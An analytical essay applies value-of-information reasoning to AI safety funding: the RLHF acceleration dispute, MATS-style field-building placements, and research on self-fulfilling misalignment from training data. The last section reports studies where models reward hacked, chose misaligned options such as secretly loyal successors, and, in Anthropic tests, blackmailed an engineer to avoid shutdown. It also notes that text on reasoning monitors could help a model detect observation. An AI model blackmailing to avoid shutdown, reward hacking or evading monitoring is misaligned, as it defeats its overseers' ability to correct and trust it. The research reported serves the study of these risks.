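| Disputed fact | Christiano's figure | Habryka's figure | Christiano's mean after the change | Habryka's mean after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ChatGPT's release | 17.5 days | 84 days | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| Share due to RLHF research | 20% | 50% | 16.5 | 3.2 |
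| Share of lost time recovered later | 60% | 0% | 16.5 | 3.2 |

The effect of the release moves the mean the most, both up and down. Any one of the three changes would make Habryka's mean positive, but none would make Christiano's negative. The loss is the product of three numbers, so it is large only if all three are large.

For the same reason, the way a funder combines the two views matters. Suppose the funder treats each fact as a separate coin toss, so that Habryka could be right about the release and wrong about the rest. The mean rises from −1.7 to +7.6, and the EVPI drops to 6.7. This funder would support the research, because Habryka then has only a one-in-eight chance of being right about everything.

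The most important fact, how much ChatGPT's release changed when powerful AI will arrive, is also the hardest to investigate. For a funder who accepts Habryka's figures but gives even odds to the two estimates of this effect, learning which is correct would be worth 5.6 days. If the funder were unsure only about the share due to RLHF, settling that would be worth 1.6 days. Two teams with the same base model could test how much RLHF adds to a product, but no experiment can show when powerful AI would have arrived without ChatGPT.

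All these results depend on the assumed gain of 20 days. If the expected gain were zero, both men's means would be negative, and if it were 50 days, both would be positive. In either case, the EVPI for the undecided funder would fall from 12.1 to about 4. The argument over acceleration determines the sign of the mean only if the gain is between 1.4 and 42 days, so an estimate of the gain would have been as useful as more debate about ChatGPT's investors. The model also leaves out Habryka's biggest worry, that ChatGPT drew in more competitors and so made AI harder to regulate.

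### Work that others would have done anyway

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He thought John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have chosen other work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

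Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the same work anyway. Suppose they would have done it so soon that only a tenth of every effect, good or bad, remains. The undecided funder's mean shrinks from −1.7 to −0.17, the spread from 32 to 3.2, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from 12.1 to 1.2. The sign is just as uncertain, but getting it wrong matters much less, as with the pamphlet that almost nobody will read.

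If replaceability shrinks good and bad effects equally, it can't change the sign of X, so learning how replaceable the work is would be worth nothing to a funder whose only alternative is to do nothing. That information becomes valuable once the money has another use, because a grant might clear a funding bar of 10 days if it would add 20, but not if it would add only 2.

Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF research had claimed both that it would make a real difference to safety and that it was unlikely to matter commercially. A funder should be suspicious of anyone who argues that others would have caused the harm anyway without applying the same reasoning to the benefit. Still, that reasoning can reduce the two effects by different amounts. Christiano argued that his team had started before RLHF was commercially important, and that companies would have developed it once it was. If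 so, the early start would have helped later safety research while making little difference to products.

Suppose that half of the gain in the model remains but only a tenth of the loss. Even with Habryka's figures, the expected gain is then 10 days and the expected loss 4.2, so the mean rises from −22 to +5.8 and the EVPI falls from 3.7 to 1.8. Whether this is realistic depends mainly on when companies would have developed RLHF without the research. If they would have had it in time for ChatGPT, the research did almost no harm, but if they would have needed several more years, Habryka's estimate of the loss still applies.

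### Choices that are still open

The EVPI of 12.1 days applies to a funder deciding in 2017. Nobody can now withdraw that money or undo the invention of RLHF, so perfect information is now worth nothing for that decision. Learning whether Christiano's work did good has decision value only if it could change choices that are still open.

One such choice is whether to fund scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Christiano's list of the research that excited him most included training models to give more correct answers to questions that human judges find hard and that offer no other feedback during training. A model that answers such questions correctly is safer to rely on but also a better product. Christiano expected this work to meet the same objections as RLHF. He tentatively thought it would do more good than harm, but stressed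 that improving RLHF isn't automatically good.

Suppose a funder's beliefs about an oversight project's net benefit have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 days. If that benefit has a correlation of 0.5 with the net benefit of the early RLHF research, learning the true net benefit of the RLHF research is like running a noisy study of the new project. By the formula for imperfect studies, this information is worth 0.5 × 30 × 0.399, or 6.0 days. If the funder already leans towards the project, with a mean of 20 days, the information is worth only 0.6 days.

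The real correlation may be lower than 0.5, because conditions have changed. ChatGPT had so much effect partly because the public had not realised how good language models were, and a new oversight method is unlikely to surprise people as much. Companies now use RLHF as standard and have their own reasons to improve it, so more of the work may be replaceable. However, Christiano told Patel that delay becomes more valuable as governments and the public prepare for AI, which would make each day of acceleration more harmful now than in 2018. With a correlation of 0.2, the answer about RLHF would be worth 2.4 days to the undecided funder and almost nothing to the one who leans towards the project.

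Some findings about RLHF would apply to other interventions better than an overall verdict on whether RLHF helped or harmed. A controlled comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, for example, would help show how much commercial value models gain from a method that makes them do what people want. The same question arises for oversight research, so one answer could inform many grants. Before deciding whether to fund a new method, a funder could also run the same test on it and ask which companies are already developing it.

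## Safety field-building

Research on RLHF might have done harm by making AI systems more profitable. Field-building might do harm if some of the people it recruits end up building more powerful AI. Anyone can look up where most former trainees now work, so part of this question is easier to answer than the dispute over RLHF. It is harder to tell how much the AI safety movement contributed to the founding of the leading AI companies.

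### What the programmes do

Field-building programmes range from student reading groups to paid research fellowships. One early introductory course offered places to 342 people, at a cost of £440 per student. MATS, one of the largest fellowships, spends far more on each person. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, its fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks and receive housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing. MATS has had 446 fellows in four years.

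Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of this work. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In March 2026 one of the team's grantmakers argued publicly that people concerned about AI risk underrate field-building. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety might almost double their own lifetime impact. This argument requires people's careers to be fairly easy to influence, which the grantmaker thought they were, partly because of two surveys.

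In 2020 and 2023, the team asked people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations. One open-ended question asked for their four most important influences, and some people gave answers like "my partner". Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25 per cent, followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, with 20 per cent.

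These answers are good evidence that the programmes influence careers, but weak evidence that they do more good than harm. The team surveyed people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work that it valued, so it was less likely to ask anyone whom a programme had put off the field or steered into harmful work. The survey also had no comparison group to show what similar people did without the programmes. Programmes that did net harm could have produced the same 60 per cent, so the figure should hardly change the mind of a funder who is unsure whether the programmes help or harm.

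Even a programme that gets someone a job may not add anyone to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, found that only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, came close to addressing this. It reports 15 cases in which an employer hired a candidate it had not otherwise been considering. Its help probably changed who got those jobs, but the cases don't show how much better the people hired were than the runners-up.

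### Where the trainees go

A programme that teaches machine learning and introduces people to AI companies could easily end up training capabilities researchers. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) answers this criticism. Most MATS fellows already had a strong technical background, so MATS believed they would have worked in AI anyway. It also paid less than an industry internship, and its application required serious engagement with AI safety, which should discourage people who only want a job in AI.

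MATS later published career data in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. Counting only jobs and internships, 35 respondents worked in safety for every one in capabilities.

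However, the 1.4 per cent represents one person. The analysis lists three alumni in capabilities work, two of whom replied too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them would have lowered the ratio from 35 to 1 to about 12 to 1. It isn't clear that all three belong in that category, since one described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

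For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 80 per cent were still in AI safety and 4.5 per cent worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, a ratio of about 18 to 1. He made these estimates quickly, without formally defining safety work, and described the 80 per cent figure as directional. Some of the 4.5 per cent may have had jobs that do little to advance AI.

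The least favourable figure comes from someone at MATS, who wrote in the discussion of the grantmaker's argument in March 2026 that its career records showed 8 alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If about 80 per cent of the 446 fellows now work in AI safety or security, as MATS says, about 45 would be working on capabilities.

### The break-even sum

With eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good. The person from MATS thought the harm was far smaller, guessing that a programme would break even if it produced 100 median capabilities researchers for every median safety researcher, though they thought 10 was also reasonable. In 2023, MATS had estimated that one more safety researcher was worth 5 to 10 more capabilities researchers.

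Another commenter used invented numbers to explain why the two might count so differently. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. Capabilities research grows by 5 per cent and safety research by 50 per cent. If the effect depends on each group's percentage growth, and the same percentage does as much good in safety as harm in capabilities, one added safety researcher offsets ten added capabilities researchers.

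On these guesses, the conclusion that the programme does more good than harm is very secure. If the break-even point is 10 capabilities hires per safety hire, the actual ratio would have to be 80 times worse than 8 safety hires per capabilities hire before the programme did net harm. If the break-even point is 100, it would have to be 800 times worse.

Missing data can't plausibly make that much difference. About 70 MATS alumni (46 per cent) answered the 2024 survey, and about 85 did not. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, surveys like this attract mostly engaged and successful alumni. But even if all the non-respondents in 2024 had gone into capabilities work, there would have been about three alumni in capabilities for every two doing safety research. Someone who thinks the break-even point is ten to one would still support the programme, so better placement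 data wouldn't help them decide whether it does net harm.

The data is worth more to someone who thinks capabilities work does much greater harm. Suppose a programme places 100 people, and a funder thinks it equally likely that 80 or 95 will go into safety and the rest into capabilities. The table measures everything in units of the good that one safety hire does, and the harm figures in its first column are assumptions.

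| Harm done by one capabilities hire | Net benefit if 80 go into safety | Net benefit if 95 go into safety | Value of learning which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +78 | +94.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +60 | +90 | 0 |
| 10 | −120 | +45 | 22.5 |
| 100 | −1,920 | −405 | 0 |

Learning where the trainees went is valuable only if the funder thinks a capabilities hire does 4 to 19 times as much harm as a safety hire does good. Below that range they would fund the programme whatever they learned, and above it they would refuse. Most people who argue about placement rates probably have estimates outside the range, so they would do better to argue about the first column.

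The low guesses for that column may be too low because they describe a median capabilities researcher. In 2023 MATS justified its estimate partly by saying that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence, such as image generation. But a programme's net benefit depends on the average harm, which a few very influential people could raise far above the median. MATS alumni who join the team that trains Anthropic's largest models, for example, have more influence than the median capabilities researcher. A few people could also raise the average good that safety researchers do far above the median, so comparing the medians may tell us little about the totals.

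The sum also depends on the assumption that safety hires do good. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said that all safety work is fundamentally capabilities work, because people are more eager to build and use an AI system once they can steer it. One commenter in the March discussion worried that safety methods might be good enough to get today's systems deployed but fail on more capable ones. If the average safety hire does harm in this way, a better placement ratio makes the programme worse.

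### What a comparison group would add

The 8-to-1 ratio reflects where alumni work, but a programme's net benefit depends on where they would have worked without it. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni go into safety and 10 into capabilities. If 70 of the 100 would have found safety jobs anyway, and 3 would have found capabilities jobs, the programme has added 10 people to safety and 7 to capabilities, a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1.

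If the break-even point is ten to one, the programme's net benefit falls from the equivalent of 79 safety hires on the raw figures to 9.3. This is still positive, but it could put the programme below the funding bar.

Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. MATS asks alumni what would have happened without it, but they can only guess. In its survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters pointed out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

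The audit proposes a cheap remedy: comparing applicants who narrowly got into these programmes with those who narrowly missed, and checking how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Most of the programmes already score their applicants and reject a large majority of them. The scores are poor at separating people near the cutoff, so the two groups should be similar. Information about people's jobs is mostly public, though the programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer alone, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes.

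The comparison would measure a programme's effect on the applicants it only just accepted. Someone from ML4Good, which runs training courses in AI safety, objected that a course for 15 people is mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Both may be right, in which case the study would help a funder decide whether to expand a programme but not whether to close it.

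Another commenter suggested a randomised trial, and Kidd asked what the main upsides would be if MATS ran one and learned its true impact. He thought a trial might help compare fellowships with other AI safety work, but said most of the alternatives already had plenty of money. If so, the funding bar is low, and finding that a programme's benefit is 9.3 instead of 79 might not change anyone's decision.

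Kidd also objected to a trial because it would turn away strong applicants when he expects powerful AI within years, and because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. These are good objections to a trial, but they don't apply to Thomas-Walters's comparison, which uses applicants the programmes have already accepted or rejected. If the comparison costs very little, even a small chance of changing a grant could make it worth doing. It could also measure how many people in each group went into capabilities work, which nobody has yet compared.

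### The founding of the AI laboratories

Someone in the March discussion made a much more serious charge than the one about trainees, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, came out of efforts to build the field concerned with existential risk. If field-building is responsible for the three companies, they wrote, its record so far is probably strongly negative, though they weren't sure it should be blamed for them.

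There is some basis for the connection. Concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy later funded. Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophic risk, and much of its early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* links to a New York Times account that says many of the three companies' backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it.

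It is much harder to say what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI might have found the same money elsewhere, and other companies might have built similar systems a little later. A training programme was also only one influence, alongside books, conferences, donors and the founders' own ambitions, so someone who blames the movement as a whole may not blame any particular grant.

Habryka, who put the effect of ChatGPT much higher than Christiano did, was less sure than the critic that the record is negative. He thought a strongly negative record was plausible but not obvious, even counting the laboratories. He argued that anyone who counts harms this broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. People in the movement have long worried publicly about AI for altruistic reasons, and others now turn to them for help in working out what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding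 AI up.

The grantmaker gave a similar reply. They thought that without the movement, the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them. They also doubted that slower progress would have added much time for useful preparation. Others have pointed out that public warnings about AI risk are more credible because the heads of the leading companies have made them too.

These replies don't quantify either side, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Counting only the trainees gives a modest benefit with little uncertainty. Counting the laboratories as well, but not the movement's influence on public debate, gives a large harm. Counting everything gives the difference between two large and poorly known quantities, so the mean could easily be close to zero while the spread is wide.

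### Learning one part of the answer

A study usually investigates one part of a question and leaves the rest as uncertain as before. Health economists call the value of eliminating all uncertainty about one part the "expected value of partial perfect information."

If X is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts, the normal formula still works. Its mean is the mean of X, since the funder acts on the whole of X. Its standard deviation is that of the part the study would reveal, because that is how much the study could change the estimate.

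The next table applies this to field-building, using assumed numbers in arbitrary units. The trainees' jobs contribute +20 to the net benefit, with a standard deviation of 5. The contribution from the founding of laboratories, including any good that came from it, has a standard deviation of 40 and a mean that varies by row.

| Mean effect of laboratories | Mean of X | Value of learning about trainees | Value of learning about laboratories | Value of learning both |
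|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +30 | almost 0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| −10 | +10 | 0.04 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| −20 | 0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| −60 | −40 | almost 0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

In every row, learning about the laboratories is worth nearly as much as learning everything. Learning about the trainees is worth something only when the rest of the evidence is almost evenly balanced. In the third row, learning about the trainees is worth 2.0 even though their contribution is almost certainly positive, because its exact size could still determine whether the total is positive or negative.

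Researchers can study the trainees much more easily than the laboratories. A funder whose estimate has a mean of zero might have to choose between a placement study that reveals the trainees' contribution exactly, worth 2.0, and a rough historical study of the laboratories. If the historical study's findings had a correlation of just 0.2 with the laboratories' true effect, it would be worth 0.2 × 16.0, or 3.2. At the same price, it would be the better purchase, despite being rough, because the laboratories' effect is more uncertain. For a funder with a mean of +10, the placement study would be worth 0.04 and the historical study about 0.4.

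This assumes that the laboratories' past effect is a guide to new grants, the only ones a funder can still decide on. The grantmaker expects future acceleration to be much smaller, because so much money and interest in AI now comes from people with no connection to safety. Suppose the laboratory effect of new grants has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 4, a tenth of the figures in the third row. The mean of X is then +18, and learning everything about X is worth less than 0.01.

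A bell curve may describe this risk poorly, though, because founding a major laboratory is rare and has very large effects. MATS says around 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Most of these start-ups are nothing like a frontier laboratory, but Anthropic was also founded by people worried about safety.

Suppose a programme's trainees do 20 units of good, but there is a small chance that one of them founds a laboratory that does 1,000 units of harm. If that chance is 2 per cent, the programme breaks even, and perfect information about whether this will happen is worth 19.6 units. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the information is worth about 1 unit.

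The most useful evidence for new grants may therefore be about the start-ups alumni are founding. A funder could ask which of them plan to train frontier models, and whether the programme encouraged them. Unlike a history of OpenAI, the answers could come in time for the funder to change the programme.

### Telling good programmes from bad ones

Habryka's main objection to field-building was that some programmes are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad, partly because the bad ones undermine what the good ones have achieved. When asked how to tell them apart, he said that, as a rough rule, the bad programmes mostly send people to places where the incentives are to build more powerful AI or to become more powerful themselves. The good ones put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening with AI.

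If he is right, an average net benefit near zero could come from a mix of programmes that clearly help and programmes that clearly harm. Suppose half of all programmes do 50 units of good each and the other half do 50 units of harm, and a funder can't tell which are which. Each programme then has an expected value of 0 and an EVPI of 25. A study that measured the average effect of field-building with no error would find zero, and the funder still would not know which programmes to support.

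This funder needs a way to sort the programmes. The table shows the value per programme of a rule that labels each one good or bad, depending on how often the label is right. In the last column, two thirds of the programmes do good, so the average effect is about +17.

| Accuracy of the rule | Value if half do good | Value if two thirds do good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 0 |
| 70% | 10 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 15 | 6.7 |
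| 90% | 20 | 11.7 |
| 100% | 25 | 16.7 |

When equal numbers of programmes help and harm, any rule for telling them apart has some value if it is right more than half the time. When two thirds of the programmes help, a rule that is right less than two thirds of the time is useless, because a programme it labels harmful is still more likely to help. A funder who can already sort programmes perfectly has no use for more information about them, however close to zero their average effect is.

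It is unclear whether anyone can do this sorting. Habryka said he was willing to register predictions about whole classes of programme and would be fairly confident in them. But he accepted that many individual organisations would help when most of their class did harm, or the reverse, so even a good rule would make a fair number of mistakes. The grantmaker partly agreed, and thought that people sceptical of some programmes could still be enthusiastic about others.

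The record of similar judgements is discouraging. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Whole programmes may be easier to judge than individuals, because differences between people partly average out. But hindsight doesn't always settle the matter. In 2026, Kidd said he was still evenly split on whether RLHF had been unnecessarily helpful to capabilities.

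People may also sort the same programme differently because they disagree about the laboratories. MATS counts a fellow joining an alignment team at Anthropic as a success. Under Habryka's rule, the same move could count against the programme, because Anthropic has strong incentives to build more powerful AI. The sorting rule therefore depends on the most uncertain part of the estimate, and better data on placements won't reduce that uncertainty.

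A simple first test of people's judgement doesn't require knowing the true net benefit of any programme. Two well-informed people with different views could independently sort the same list of programmes into good and bad. Wherever they disagree, only one of them can be right, so if they agree on 60 per cent of the list, their average accuracy can't be higher than 80 per cent (60 plus half of the remaining 40). Agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, since they could share the same mistakes, but frequent disagreement would show that a funder shouldn't rely on either of them alone.

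## Writing about misaligned AI that ends up in training data

Another worry about AI safety work is that models might learn the behaviour described in writing about how AI might go wrong. People write this material to inform others, but developers also train models on it. Researchers can test part of this worry by training the same kind of language model twice on different text, whereas nobody can rerun the founding of OpenAI without the AI safety movement.

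### The hypothesis

Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that if a powerful model learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, it becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use post-training to make it act as an assistant, but their examples can't cover every situation. In situations the examples don't cover, the model may behave like the AIs described in its pretraining text. If those AIs mostly deceive their makers and resist being switched off, the model may do the same.

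Some early evidence came from Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about whether Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to reward hack (to get a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly). The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. After training, the model reward hacked either more often or less often, depending on the documents' content.

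In tests with a fictional company, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later said it believed the original source of this behavior was internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence behind this. In one test, the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was then relying less on its training as Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI made it misbehave less. These results are good evidence that a model's expectations about AI affect what it does, but weaker evidence that frightening stories created those expectations. Good examples might have helped even if the model had started with no particular idea of how an AI would act. Turner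 himself called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

### Four models trained on different text

A direct test has to change the text and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Models of this size are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words):

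- The first model learned from ordinary web text.
- The second learned from the same text without documents that mentioned AI or menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the text.
- The third learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents in which AIs misbehave, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth learned from ordinary web text plus a similar number of documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

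The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action always has some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

Most of the questions came from articles and similar sources about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, so these questions test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

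| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Turner's hypothesis, since the model gave fewer misaligned answers when it had seen little about AI. But the filter removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI along with the warnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the warnings.

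The evidence in the third row is weaker. Adding billions of tokens about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Each question had two options, so random guessing would score 50 per cent, and even this model scored about that. Tice and colleagues also had the budget for only one run of each kind, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance. The effect of the text about well-behaved AI is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions.

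### Whether the effects survive later training

After these tests, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on good example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. They then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and repeated the article questions. The model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given extra text about well-behaved AI.

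The model that had seen extra text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added the text about misaligned AI only towards the end of pretraining, its bad effect lasted. So it isn't even clear whether this kind of text makes a finished model better or worse.

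Other researchers have had mixed results with text about good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent with stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic wants it to follow. The improvement from the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. In related work, Anthropic trained models on documents about intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples of it. This beat fine-tuning alone at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

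OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up on the work of Tice and colleagues, with less encouraging results. According to the summary by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

Baines and colleagues also ran their own experiments, on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter instead of picking the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When the two later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

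The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who had only talked to the model would not have noticed the change.

If a few examples can override that much text about good principles, they can probably also override stories about evil AI. But developers have to think of the right examples first, and the worry is about situations they haven't foreseen. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. In the largest model, training on the charter documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, so the background text helped where the examples gave no guidance, but not reliably.

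### Whether to publish

An essay about misaligned AI affects both its human readers and the models trained on it. The experiments measure only the effect on models. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which people lose control of AI, and it defends such writing in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that post-training matters more than pretraining and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" of text, while the benefit of getting people to think about AI's future is much larger.

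Figures from Tice and colleagues allow a rough check of the second claim. They added roughly 5.5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AI to the training data, and the rate of misaligned answers, measured before post-training, rose by 6 percentage points. An essay of 10,000 tokens is 550,000 times shorter. If the effect is proportional to length, the essay would raise the rate by about 0.00001 percentage points, and by less in a commercial model trained on far more text.

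An essay might matter more than its length suggests if many sites copy it, or if a later model identifies with the one it describes. Even if that made the essay a thousand times as influential, the effect would be about 0.01 points. This doesn't prove that publishing does more good than harm, because most essays don't change many people's minds either. But a writer who expects to inform a large audience is unlikely to decide against publishing because of any result these experiments could plausibly produce.

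Suppose a writer's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 units for an essay's effect on people and 2 units for its effect through training data. If the two effects are independent, even a perfect measurement of the training effect would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the essay's net benefit. If a laboratory result has a correlation of 0.5 with the real training effect, its correlation with the net benefit is about 0.1. The experiment is worth 0.4 units to a writer who expects a net benefit of zero, and practically nothing to one who expects +5. The steroid trial avoided this problem because it measured deaths, which were most of what doctors wanted to know about.

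*Consider keeping your threat models private* takes the opposite view from the AI Futures Project. It uses the experiment by Hu and colleagues to argue that publishing a description of how AI might do harm could make AI more likely to cause that harm. The case for privacy is strongest for technical details that few people need. Tice and colleagues give the example of text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

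A writer might be close to indifferent about publishing material like this, but they have other options. They could send it privately to the people who need it or, as a commenter on Turner's post suggested, publish it on a site that tries to block programs that collect training data. If one of these options keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm, the writer can choose it without waiting for an experiment.

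The argument is different for all such writing taken together, because its total effect on models could be large. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked Turner to state that people had not been wrong to produce this text, and that the intervention should be on the AIs instead. Turner replied that this was an empirical question, because public discussion would do harm if the effect was strong and developers did nothing about it, but he guessed that AI risk was worth talking about. He then added a note that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make too little difference among trillions of tokens.

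Another commenter argued that writing about misaligned AI could have been a mistake only if ordinary human text is otherwise safe to train on. If ordinary text is dangerous for other reasons, the commenter said, people need the warnings. The commenter added that it was too late to avoid such writing entirely once *2001: A Space Odyssey* had come out. This last point holds only if a little such writing does as much damage as a lot. If the damage grows with the amount, later writing still adds to it.

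### Whether to filter

A developer can leave text out of training without stopping anyone from reading it, so the net benefit of filtering doesn't depend on how the text affects human readers. The same experiment is therefore a much better guide to the net benefit of filtering than to that of publishing.

The filter had little effect on the small model's general abilities. After post-training, the model trained on filtered text averaged 48 per cent on seven standard tests, compared with 49 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. A more serious drawback might appear only in more capable models. One commenter on Turner's post hoped to use slightly superhuman AI to align much more powerful systems, and didn't see how that AI could help without knowing how alignment can fail.

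Filtering reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 31 per cent, which might have persuaded an undecided developer to filter if there were no other remedy. But adding text about well-behaved AI reduced them to 9 per cent, and Tice and colleagues found that doing both worked about as well as adding the text alone. A developer who can add text therefore has little reason to fund more research on broad filtering, unless adding text turns out not to work in large models. These results don't settle whether to filter only a few especially dangerous documents, such as those about monitoring.

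### Whether to add text about well-behaved AI

Developers can add this text late and with little compute. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of it in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After post-training, without the instruction to be harmless, this model gave misaligned answers to 15 per cent of the article questions, compared with 13 per cent for the model that had seen such text throughout. The models with added text scored 2 to 4 points lower on the standard tests.

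The value of adding the text also depends on how well other remedies work. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises users on ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail one, fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. They found that their methods worked better together than separately, so a developer might still want to add the text, but its benefit is only the improvement it adds to that from the conversations.

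A developer could reasonably be undecided about adding this text, since the Anthropic results are encouraging and OpenAI's are not. If the benefit survives reasoning training in a large model, the text is probably worth adding. If it disappears, the developer would lose some capability and get no benefit in return. A plausible result could therefore change the choice in either direction.

Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, which are chips used to train AI. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, four runs would cost $200,000. Suppose a developer's beliefs about the net benefit of adding the text to its next large model's training data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $50 million. The table shows how much an experiment would be worth, based on the formula for imperfect studies, at different correlations (ρ) between its result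 and that net benefit.

| ρ | Mean of 0 | Mean of $10 million | Mean of $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.0 million | $42,000 | 27 cents |
| 0.3 | $6.0 million | $2.3 million | $300,000 |
| 0.5 | $10.0 million | $5.8 million | $2.1 million |

For a developer with no preference, an experiment with a correlation of only 0.1 is worth ten times what it costs. Any result will settle the decision, and it will lead to the right choice slightly more often than not. With $50 million at stake, that is worth $2 million. But if the mean is more than about $7 million from zero in either direction, the experiment is worth less than the $200,000 it costs, because it is too unlikely to change the decision.

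The true correlation might well be low. Models with 6.9 billion parameters can choose between two written answers, but they can't carry out long tasks with tools, where misaligned behaviour would do the most damage. Tice and colleagues also left out reasoning training, the stage at which the effect faded in OpenAI's work.

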